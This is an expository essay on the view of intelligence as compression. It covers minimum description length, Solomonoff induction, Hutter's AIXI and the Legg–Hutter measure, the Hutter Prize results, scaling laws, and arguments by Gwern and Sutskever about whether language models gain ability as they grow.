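# Intelligence as compression: what Hutter's and Chollet's accounts imply for scaling data and parameters

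## Prediction, code length and scaling laws

Intelligence as compression is the view that learning from data amounts to finding a shorter description of the data. Someone who notices a regularity in the data can use it to record the data in fewer symbols. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* therefore equates learning with compression, so the more a learner can compress the data, the more it has learned about them. Marcus Hutter built a general theory of intelligence on this idea, in which an agent predicts by compressing its past experience and uses those predictions to plan.

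The idea became important in practice with large language models, which developers train on an objective mathematically the same as compression. The models have improved with more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If learning is compression, do these gains continue until nothing is left to compress? And is compression the right way to think about intelligence? The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, lecture slides from Tsinghua University, Li accepts compression as an account of inductive inference (drawing general patterns from data already in hand) but doubts that it can explain what drives an agent to explore and gather new data.

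### Why a predictor is a compressor

Suppose a sender and receiver have the same predictor, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next outcome, and the sender wants to transmit a sequence of outcomes exactly. To keep the message short, the sender should give likely outcomes shorter codes than unlikely ones. In information theory, the ideal code length for an outcome with predicted probability p is −log2 p bits. This is 1 bit at probability 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9, and about 6.6 bits at 0.01. Only two binary strings have length one, just as at most two outcomes can each have a probability of one half or more. A predictor can therefore shorten the code for one outcome only by lengthening the code for others.

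A code length of 0.15 bits is possible, even though nobody can send a fraction of a bit, because arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, encodes the whole sequence as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides that interval into segments, one for each possible first outcome, each as wide as the outcome's predicted probability. It keeps the segment for the outcome that occurred, divides it again according to the predictions for the second outcome, and repeats this until the sequence ends. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the four letters "AIXI". The example model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, which narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45. After "A", it gives "I" a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After all four letters, seven binary digits are enough to specify a number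 inside the final interval. The receiver divides the original interval using the same predictor, reads off "A" from the segment that contains the number, and repeats the division to recover the other letters.

The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, and specifying an interval of width w takes about −log2 w bits. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message, however long it is. A hundred outcomes that each had probability 0.9 take 15.2 bits in theory and 17 in practice, while recording each one as a yes or no would take 100.

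A compressor's code lengths can also be converted into predictions. If the file compressor gzip needs fewer extra bits to store a text with "e" added at the end than with "q" added, then "e" gets a higher probability as the next letter. Delétang and colleagues used gzip in this way to generate new data.

### Entropy and the cost of a model's errors

The code length of one outcome depends partly on chance, so the average code length is more useful. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. A predictor that always assigns it a probability of 0.9 uses 0.15 bits when the event happens and 3.3 bits when it does not, an average of 0.47 bits. A predictor with no information assigns 0.5 and uses 1 bit every time. A predictor that assigns 0.99 averages 0.68 bits, because it saves very little when the event happens and uses 6.6 bits when it does not.

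Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no lossless code can beat 0.47 bits on average here. That floor is the entropy of the source. The average a predictor really achieves is its cross-entropy, and the two stand in an exact relation:

average code length = entropy of the data + cost of the model's errors

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.53 bits for the ignorant predictor and 0.21 for the overconfident one. Learning can reduce only this term, because the entropy is noise that remains even when the predictor is perfect.

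### The shortest program

Entropy is defined for a source with known probabilities, and most data sets don't come with one. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string, as the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings, because a program in one language can run in another if you add an interpreter of fixed length. The first million digits of π have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program computes them, but a compressor that uses only the frequency of each digit saves almost nothing, because the digits occur about equally often.

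Few strings can be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. According to Grünwald, at most a fraction 2^−k of all strings of a given length can be compressed by more than k bits. For a string of fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million, whatever code the sender fixed in advance.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Running every program in order of length until one prints the string fails, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them. Any other method fails too. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds some large number of bits, such as a billion. The second program consists of the first one, a few extra lines and the number itself, so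 if the number is large enough, the program is far shorter than that many bits. Yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, so the first program cannot exist.

Any working compressor still gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, but there is no general way to tell whether that bound is tight. We therefore can't generally tell when nothing is left to compress. A learner that has stopped improving may have only noise left, or it may have failed to find the shortest program. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which Hutter builds, has the same problem.

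### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes the idea usable by restricting attention to a class of descriptions whose lengths a computer can calculate. In its simplest form the description has two parts. The sender first states a hypothesis H, then the data D encoded with the help of H, and MDL selects the hypothesis that minimizes

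L(H) + L(D|H),

where L is a length in bits. Grünwald illustrates regularity with three strings of 10,000 bits: "0001" repeated 2,500 times, a record of fair coin tosses, and a string with about four times as many zeros as ones. Approximate two-part lengths for them, at eight bits per character of program and 14 bits to state how many ones a string contains, are as follows.

| String | Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data given it | Total |
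|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0001" repeated | Coin that lands 1 a quarter of the time | 14 | 8,113 | 8,127 |
| "0001" repeated | Program that prints "0001" 2,500 times | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Fair coin tosses | Fair coin | almost 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fair coin tosses | The string itself, written out | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| One-fifth ones | Coin that lands 1 a fifth of the time | 14 | 7,219 | 7,233 |

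The coin hypothesis captures a real feature of the first string, the share of ones, but not their order. For the fair tosses, a hypothesis that reproduces the data perfectly gives no net saving, because writing it down takes as many bits as it saves. This is how MDL guards against overfitting, the error of treating chance patterns in a sample as laws. A curve with enough coefficients will pass through any set of points, but the coefficients take bits to write down.

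### Language models and pretraining

A language model is a function that assigns a probability to a sequence of text by computing the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Tokens are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den" while "beautiful" stays whole. Byte pair encoding, a widely used method of choosing the tokens, began as a data compression algorithm. The model's parameters, which can number from millions to more than a trillion, determine the probabilities it assigns.

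Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect a large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and have the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model assigns a higher probability to the tokens that occurred. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token is the right answer. Later stages train the model to follow instructions or to reason through problems.

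Pretraining reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p over tokens. This is the cross-entropy defined above. Measured in bits, it is the number of bits per token that an arithmetic coder would need using the model as its predictor. Because models split text into tokens differently, researchers often compare them by converting the loss to bits per byte of the original text.

That figure leaves out the length of the model. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size when the parameters weren't counted, against 32.3% for gzip. At two bytes a parameter, however, the model takes up 14 gigabytes, and the two-part total was more than fourteen times the size of the original file. Under MDL, the model is therefore a poor choice for compressing a gigabyte of text. That conclusion changes with more data, because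 the same 14 gigabytes amount to less than 0.06 bits per token when spread over the 2 trillion tokens of Llama 2's pretraining.

A sender can also avoid transmitting the parameters. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained model, and both train it on each stretch of text after coding it. The message then consists of the training program and the encoded text. The length of the encoded text is called the prequential code length, which is the total number of bits needed to encode every item using predictions made before training on it. For large networks, this makes the message much shorter than sending the parameters would, but both sides have to run the whole training process.

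### The form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. The most common form has three terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants estimated from training runs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponents as a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

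The terms correspond to the earlier split between entropy and error. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of the same text would have. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text and estimate it at 1.69 nats, or about 2.4 bits, per token. The other two terms make up the model's excess loss. A/N^a is the amount by which even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal, and B/D^b is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

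Two models from DeepMind show how the terms trade off. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fitted formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94, so Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

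Under this formula, adding parameters and data always lowers the loss, but each further reduction of the same size takes more of them. Halving the size penalty takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens. Adding parameters while the data stays fixed will not bring the loss down to E, because the data penalty doesn't change.

These conclusions hold only where the fitted formula is accurate. Nobody has observed E, the value the curve approaches as N and D go to infinity. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. Finding a scaling law also requires trying many settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models under varying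 settings, such as the learning rate, and fitted a law to the best result at each size. They could see no law with 4 combinations of settings per size, and obtained an accurate one only with 256.

### Loss and capability

By definition, a model's code for a text gets shorter when its loss on that text falls. The further claim that the model has become more capable, meaning that it succeeds at more of the tasks people set it, needs evidence.

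Chinchilla supports the link between lower loss and better task performance. It had a lower loss than Gopher, also a DeepMind model, and beat it by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The link is far less regular across tasks in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

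One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, while success at a task may depend on only a few. Another is that the most probable continuation can be the wrong answer. van Duijn and colleagues describe a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. In all the worked examples, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose. The model is then tested on a case where a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Small models performed at about chance level, and larger ones did worse than chance, apparently because they had picked up the misleading pattern in the examples.

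## Hutter's account: compression joined to planning

Around 2000, Marcus Hutter combined two older ideas into a theory of an ideal agent, which he called AIXI. The first was Ray Solomonoff's account, from the 1960s, of how an ideal learner would predict. The second was decision theory, which explains how an agent should act on its predictions. Hutter and Shane Legg later used the same mathematics to define a numerical measure of intelligence.

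### Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's method keeps every hypothesis that a computer can express, instead of selecting one as MDL does, and gives the simpler ones more weight. The weights come from a thought experiment in which a universal computer, one that can run any program, runs a program made of random coin tosses. The chance of producing a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol of a sequence, the learner discards the programs whose output contradicts what it has seen and takes a weighted vote among the rest.

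A program can also compute probabilities instead of fixed symbols, which leads to the form of the mixture that Hutter uses:

M(x) = sum over all computable sources μ of 2^−K(μ) · μ(x)

In this formula, x is the sequence so far, a source μ is a rule that assigns a probability to every sequence, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. A source loses weight when it assigns a low probability to what happens next.

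The table below shows a mixture of only three sources, with invented program lengths. The data are ten 1s followed by a 0.

| Source | Program length | Starting weight | Share of the weight after ten 1s | Share after the 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Fair coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Ten 1s, then always 0 | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1.5% | 97% |

After ten 1s, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of about 98%. "Ten 1s, then always 0" fits the data as well as "Always 1", but its program is six bits longer, so it has only 1/64 as much weight. When the 0 arrives, the weight of "Always 1" falls to zero and the longer program gets almost all the weight.

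### A limit on total error

Suppose the data come from one of the sources in the mixture, μ. Because M contains μ with weight 2^−K(μ), M gives any sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. In terms of code length, this means

code length under M ≤ code length under μ + K(μ)

The mixture therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits to encode the whole sequence, however long it is, than someone who knew the source from the start. In the terms of the previous section, the model's errors add at most K(μ) bits in total.

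Solomonoff's own bound expresses the limit in probabilities. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, take the error at each step to be the difference between the probability M gives to a 1 and the true probability. Then

expected sum of squared errors ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ)

If a 1,000-bit program describes the source, the squared errors add up to at most 347 on average. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such errors is below 35,000, even in an endless sequence.

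Even an ideal learner, then, stops improving on a source once it has learned it. It can save at most K(μ) bits by learning the source, and after that, each new symbol still takes its entropy in bits to encode, on average. Neither more data from that source nor a larger learner can then improve predictions, so gains from scaling on one fixed source must end at some point.

We can't tell from the bound when that point comes. Nobody knows K(μ) for something like human writing, and it could be enormous. The bound also limits only the total of the errors, not when they occur. A source that behaves simply for a million steps and then changes needs a program only slightly longer than one that never changes, but the learner still mispredicts when the change comes. The guarantee also covers only sources that a computer could simulate.

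### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on the sequence it predicts, whereas an agent's actions change what it observes next. At each step in Hutter's setting, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The environment is an unknown program q that computes percepts from actions. AIXI gives each such program the weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length, and drops every program that would have returned different percepts from those received, given the actions taken so far.

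The remaining weights determine how probable each possible future is under each course of action. AIXI plans backwards from a final step m. At step m it would take the action with the highest expected reward. At the step before, it would take the action with the highest expected total, given that it will choose well at step m. It continues in this way back to the present step t. Written out, the action it takes is

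a_t = argmax over a_t of Σ_{e_t} … max over a_m of Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q)

Each a is an action, each e is a percept and each r is the reward in that percept. The last sum covers all programs q that would return exactly these percepts, past and future, in response to these actions. After acting, AIXI receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

Matt Mahoney, who maintains a public ranking of text compressors, gives a simpler summary in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006). He writes that an agent can do no better than guess that the shortest program consistent with its history controls the environment. This is usually close to what AIXI does, but AIXI also gives weight to longer programs, which can change its choice when the stakes are high enough.

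An example with two buttons shows how planning leads to exploration. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent has ten presses. Pressing left throughout earns 5. Trying the right button first earns 10 if it gives 1, and 4.5 if it gives 0, because the agent can switch to the left button. If the programs for the two possibilities are equally long, trying the right button earns 7.25 on average, so AIXI tries it. If the program in which the right button gives 1 is 5 bits longer than the other, its probability drops to 1 in 33 and the average falls to 4.67. AIXI then presses left all ten times and never learns what the right button does.

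As the previous section described, Li doubted that compression can explain what drives an agent to explore. In Hutter's theory, that drive comes from planning rather than compression. AIXI explores when the information it would gain can raise its later reward.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In the FAQ of a compression contest that he funds, the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter turned this into a formula in 2007:

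Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count more than complex ones. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximizes expected reward under the same weights.

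An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 2^−10, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of 2^−20, so the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. If agent A earns 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one, its weighted total is 513 in units of 2^−20. If agent B earns 0.6 and 0, its total is about 614. B is therefore rated more intelligent, although it fails completely in the complex environment. Complex environments can still matter as a group, because there are many more of them.

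This definition measures intelligence by reward across environments, not by compression. Compression is the basis for weighting the environments, and an ideal agent would use it to work out which environment it is in. A system that compressed its observations perfectly and then acted at random would score badly. A hand-written program that happened to act well everywhere would score as highly as a system that had learned to. The formula also doesn't account for how much the agent knew at the start, which is partly why Chollet rejects a universal scale of this kind.

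Hutter argues in the Hutter Prize FAQ that better compression means better prediction, and that an agent must predict its environment well to act well in it. In the FAQ's example, someone who recognizes a string as the digits of π can both compress it and predict its next digit. Decision theory then specifies how to choose actions given the predictions.

A language model with a lower loss predicts its training text better. This makes it more intelligent in Hutter's sense only if the text contains information about the environments in which the model will act, and if some planning process uses the better predictions.

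### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006 to encourage work on the predictive half. Its web page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, presents the contest as a way to replace the slippery concept of intelligence with file sizes, which are hard numbers. Contestants originally had to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. In 2020 Hutter moved to a one-gigabyte extract called enwik9 and raised the prize fund tenfold to €500,000. A contestant who beats the record size by a given percentage wins that percentage of the fund, and the improvement must be at least 1%.

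Compression must be lossless, which means that the program has to reproduce every byte of the original. People remember the gist of a text and forget the wording, but Hutter argues in his FAQ that a test of intelligence should still require exact reproduction, because nobody can say in advance what is noise. Typists who swap y and z, for instance, may be using a German keyboard, and a compressor that linked the typo to the subject of the article would have found a real pattern. Contestants can also treat errors separately, by compressing a corrected text and adding a list of the corrections to undo. Mahoney adds that a lossy contest would need human judges to decide whether the restored text meant the same thing, and that dropping the exact wording would save little space. If there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence with the same meaning, storing only the meaning saves about 10 bits.

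The size of the decompressor counts because a contestant could otherwise hide the text inside it. For example, a one-gigabyte decompressor could print enwik9 from an empty archive. Counting both parts makes the score a two-part code length, as in MDL. It also rules out the usual approach to large neural networks, in which developers train the network beforehand and ship the parameters. The FAQ recommends training during compression instead, which makes the message length the prequential code length from the previous section.

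The Hutter Prize rules also limit computing resources. A program may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, but no graphics processor, and it must finish in about 50 hours on the organizers' test machines. Hutter wants the prize to reward ideas instead of spending, and the FAQ argues that graphics processors favor methods that split into many identical operations.

By late October 2026 the record stood at 100,424,672 bytes, which Vladimir Ivanov had reached in July.

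| Date | Program | Total size in bytes | Reduction from previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9v1.8 (baseline) | 116,673,681 | |
| May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |
| June 2026 | cmix-lex | 109,671,639 | 1.0% |
| 19 July 2026 | cmix-obias | 108,521,870 | 1.0% |
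| 24 July 2026 | fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | 7.5% |

Hutter wrote in the FAQ that he expected improvements of at most 1% a year for about twenty years, though he allowed for a sudden breakthrough. Contestants have shrunk the file by 14% in seven years, and half of that came from Ivanov's entry.

Programs in the cmix family run many small predictors side by side and mix their probabilities, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. They resemble a small, practical version of Solomonoff's mixture. The contest's limits on computing also strongly affect how entries are designed. According to the documentation for *cmix-obias*, David Freelan's entry, 15 optimizations made the program 76% faster, and Freelan used the time saved to run a larger neural network of 256 cells as one of the components. The entry also includes 23,002 bytes of weights for a small correction network that he trained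 in advance.

### Text compression and the Turing test

Mahoney gives a further reason to compress text in particular, arguing that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

His argument starts from the probabilities that people implicitly assign to language. English speakers find "recognize speech" a more likely phrase than "reckon eyes peach", although the two sound almost the same. Call this human distribution P. An ideal compressor of human text would have to know P, and a machine that knew P could also answer questions. For a question q and a possible answer a, it would compute

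P(a | q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

and choose its answer at random according to these probabilities. Its answers would then have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge would have nothing to go on. Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share exactly the same P. Dropping that assumption helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will excuse small deviations.

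One obvious objection is that people can hold a conversation but can't compress text. Mahoney replies that they do the hard part, which is to judge what is likely. They fail at the coding because it requires the sender and receiver to agree exactly on every probability, which computers can do easily but no two people do.

Hutter's FAQ makes a similar case with a passage on markup languages from which he has removed twelve words. A reader can restore a few of them by matching patterns in the nearby text. One missing word gives the number of items in a list, so the reader has to count them, and others require some knowledge of the subject. A reader who understands more can restore more words, so an editor could delete more of them without loss.

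Mahoney's argument holds for an ideal compressor of human dialogue. It doesn't show how much closer a program gets to that ideal by saving another megabyte on an encyclopedia. Human performance on the file would be a reference point, but Mahoney noted in 2006 that nobody had measured it. Claude Shannon's 1950 experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, or 75 to 163 megabytes for a gigabyte of text. The current record, 0.80 bits per byte, is within that range, but the comparison is loose because about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and markup rather than prose.

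Passing the Turing test also differs from doing well on the Legg–Hutter measure. A machine that answered according to P would make human mistakes as often as people do, since P predicts them. An agent designed to maximize reward should give the right answer, even where most people would get it wrong. Predicting human text well helps such an agent only if it can use what it has learned about the world for something other than imitation.

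### The problem of uncomputability

Solomonoff's mixture, AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure all rely on sums over every program, which no computer can calculate. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, as the last section explained, so if a contestant for the prize found the shortest possible program for enwik9, nobody could confirm that it was the shortest.

The usual reply is that an ideal can guide practical work without being reachable. Hutter proved that a restricted version of AIXI, called AIXItl, is computable. It considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps, and it takes time proportional to t · 2^l. This is still infeasible in practice, since 2^l has more than 300 digits when l is only 1,000. Other approximations depart further from the theory but can be run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2011) replaces the mixture over all programs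 with a mixture over a limited family of prediction trees, and replaces the full search over futures with random sampling. Its agent learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

A deeper problem is that the shortest description of some data may be useless to any real learner. Hutter's FAQ gives an example. If the universe follows computable laws from a simple starting state, a program could simulate the whole universe, find the copy of enwik9 in it and print it. That program might be only a few kilobytes long, about 20,000 times smaller than the current record for compressing enwik9, but no one could ever run it.

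Levin complexity, a well-known way to add running time to the theory, changes little because it adds only one bit to a program's complexity for each doubling of its running time. According to the FAQ, a compressor that took 30 days instead of one second would have only 21 bits added, less than three bytes. The prize therefore sets a hard limit on running time instead of adding a penalty for it. Any argument from Hutter's theory to real language models has the same problem, because a theory without computing limits doesn't account for structure that would take too much computation to find.

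### The choice of universal machine

Changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest program by at most the length of an interpreter. This does little harm to prediction, because the limit on the mixture's extra code length shifts by at most the same amount. A 1,000-bit interpreter is negligible for a learner with a terabyte of text, but not for one with a handful of examples.

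In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. They built a machine on which the shortest programs describe environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy but give no further reward once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy as long as doing so earns it some reward. It never deviates to check whether the rewards would stop, for the same reason that it never pressed the right button in the earlier example. Unlike a predictor, which sees the data that refute its odd starting assumptions, an agent can act in ways that keep it from ever seeing them.

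The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. In the example with agents A and B, a different machine could give the first environment a complexity of 20 bits and the second a complexity of 10 bits. A would then score 1,024.5 and B only 0.6, which reverses their ranking. Leike and Hutter proved more generally that, for suitable machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, although it might still serve as a gold standard.

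One response is to insist on a natural machine, without specially built shortcuts. Ordinary programming languages have fairly short interpreters for each other, and none of them gives an especially short description of an endless punishment for disobeying one arbitrary policy. However, nobody has a formal definition of "natural" that settles the matter. Another response is to change the agent. Leike, Hutter and two colleagues showed in 2016 that an agent can avoid the trap if it repeatedly picks one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Such an agent keeps exploring, and in the long run its expected reward approaches the best available from the position it has reached. Even with this guarantee about learning, a Legg–Hutter score means little until someone has fixed the machine, and the choice affects comparisons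 between agents as well as the scores themselves.

### Whether the prize tests the right scale

The essayist Gwern Branwen accepts the idea behind the prize but objects to the contest's small scale. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the contest counts the model's size against an entry, allows only one processor core and supplies only one gigabyte of text. Those conditions exclude the large models and data sets with which AI has improved. Branwen calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, and better by 0.01 bits per byte, would need about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. Branwen also finds that in twenty years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI research, apart from the use of its files as test data.

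Gwern's proposed replacement would score frozen models on how well they predict Wikipedia edits made after submission, within a fixed computing budget. Contestants couldn't memorize those edits, so the score would no longer have to include the model's size. Each contestant would also receive the current champion's predictions and get credit only for the bits saved beyond them.

Hutter's FAQ already addresses part of the criticism by suggesting that networks be trained during compression, or that the contest use larger collections of text. It also defends the limits, arguing that a good idea should show its value in 100 hours as well as in 10,000. Larger collections would help because the model's size, which counts toward the compressed total, becomes smaller relative to the text as the text grows, as it did for Llama 2 in the previous section. Gwern's objection therefore applies to the contest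 and its one-gigabyte file, not to the link between compression and intelligence.

A recent attempt with far more hardware gives a sense of how much the prize's computing limits restrict compression. Tommy He (2026) entered *tufazip* in Mahoney's benchmark, which uses the same file and counts the decompressor but doesn't impose those limits. He used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 163 million parameters, which would take up 326 megabytes at two bytes each, about three times the size of the final result. Instead of including them in the compressed file, he started the model from a much smaller network that he had trained in advance and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, and let it keep learning as it worked through the file. The total came to 105,388,353 bytes. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning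 AI transformer*, reported that two of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors take about a week to compress or decompress the file.

That result is nearly 5% larger than Ivanov's prize record. Downing counted a dozen compressors with better scores than tufazip, all hybrids that combine a neural network with other methods. So on one gigabyte of text, a neural network on its own wasn't the best compressor, even with a lot of extra computing power. This fits Gwern's view that the file is too small to show the advantages of scale. It also means that a good score on enwik9 is weak evidence of which methods would win with a thousand times as much text.

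### Hutter on language models and scaling

Hutter's comments on neural networks in the Hutter Prize FAQ are mostly favourable. He writes that language processing has succeeded tremendously by training on billions of words, and that huge Transformers have reached the shortest code lengths on the prize's files when they train during compression, but run too slowly to qualify. He regards perplexity, the standard score for language models, as a sound measure because it is another form of code length. He complains that researchers usually ignore the size of the model and test on text that may overlap with the training data.

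Hutter also accepts that, with the same algorithm, more computing power and memory give better compression, both on enwik9 and in language processing generally. He treats this as a reason for the prize's resource limits, since he wants to measure the progress that comes from better algorithms. He adds that he would be thrilled if an algorithm from the contest excelled at some AI task when given a thousand times the resources.

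Hutter measures success against human performance. He estimates that enwik9 contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, and argues that a compressor that beat people on it would predict better than they do and should therefore be smarter. He thinks most people would agree that exceeding human performance in human environments amounts to artificial general intelligence. He also thinks text alone could plausibly be enough for this, citing the deafblind writer Helen Keller as evidence that a person can learn about the visible world through language.

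In the FAQ, Hutter takes the view that better compression of human knowledge brings a system closer to general intelligence, and he observes that more resources improve compression. He does not predict in it that language models will keep gaining ability as developers add data and parameters. In 2021 he presented a mathematical theory of learning curves, which addresses the separate question of how quickly errors should fall as a learner sees more data.

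## The case that ability grows while structure remains

Several other people argue that a language model will keep gaining ability as its developers add data and parameters, for as long as the data contain regularities that the model hasn't learned. Hutter's FAQ doesn't make this prediction. Their argument combines theorems with conjectures, and Hutter's 2021 theory of learning curves affects how much scaling laws can support it.

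### The last bits

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern Branwen's essay in response, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, explains why predicting text might eventually require understanding it. The essay follows a model through training and gives rough figures for its loss at each stage.

| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
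|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Words, punctuation and plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns, genre and a few human-sounding sentences in a row |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

Improvements in a model's knowledge reduce the loss by less as that knowledge gets deeper. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability needs one more bit to encode this sentence than a model that predicts "she" with certainty. That is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Some skills, such as tracking which characters in a story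 are dead or recognizing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, may save one bit only once in every 10,000 characters, which lowers the loss by 0.0001 bits per character.

Gwern estimated that the models of the time were more than 0.4 bits per character worse than people at predicting text. In Gwern's words, "the last bits are deepest", because any mistake adds bits, so the gap had to include everything the models still got wrong about logic, causes and other minds.

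A model could also narrow the gap by memorizing. Gwern accepts that networks do this first, because a short list of facts is easier to store than a general method. He supposes that a network could hold tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a procedure for addition would take. But there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, and a full table of the answers would fill about 140 megabytes, while the procedure stays the same length however many sums the text contains. Under the minimum description length principle, the general rule becomes the shorter description once there are enough examples. A model trained to predict all of the sums should therefore learn to do arithmetic.

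GPT-3 seemed to support this. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. But Gwern could not say which abilities the next reduction in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who could. The essay's estimate that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss appears to compare a figure in bits with one in nats. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter.

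### Compression across data sets

Developers train a model to predict text but want it to do other things, such as answer questions or translate. In a 2023 talk, "An Observation on Generalization", OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever tried to explain why learning to predict text should help with these other tasks. He gave the talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. A machine transcript appears in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*.

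Call the large body of raw data X and the data for the task Y. A good compressor that receives both files together should do at least as well as it does on each separately:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

Any bits a compressor saves on file Y by first learning from file X come from structure that the two files share. Suppose Y contains the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which take 2,000 bits on their own. If X is an encyclopedia, and a compressor that has learned from it gives each right answer a probability of 0.9, Y takes 152 bits. The 1,848 bits saved measure how much X helped.

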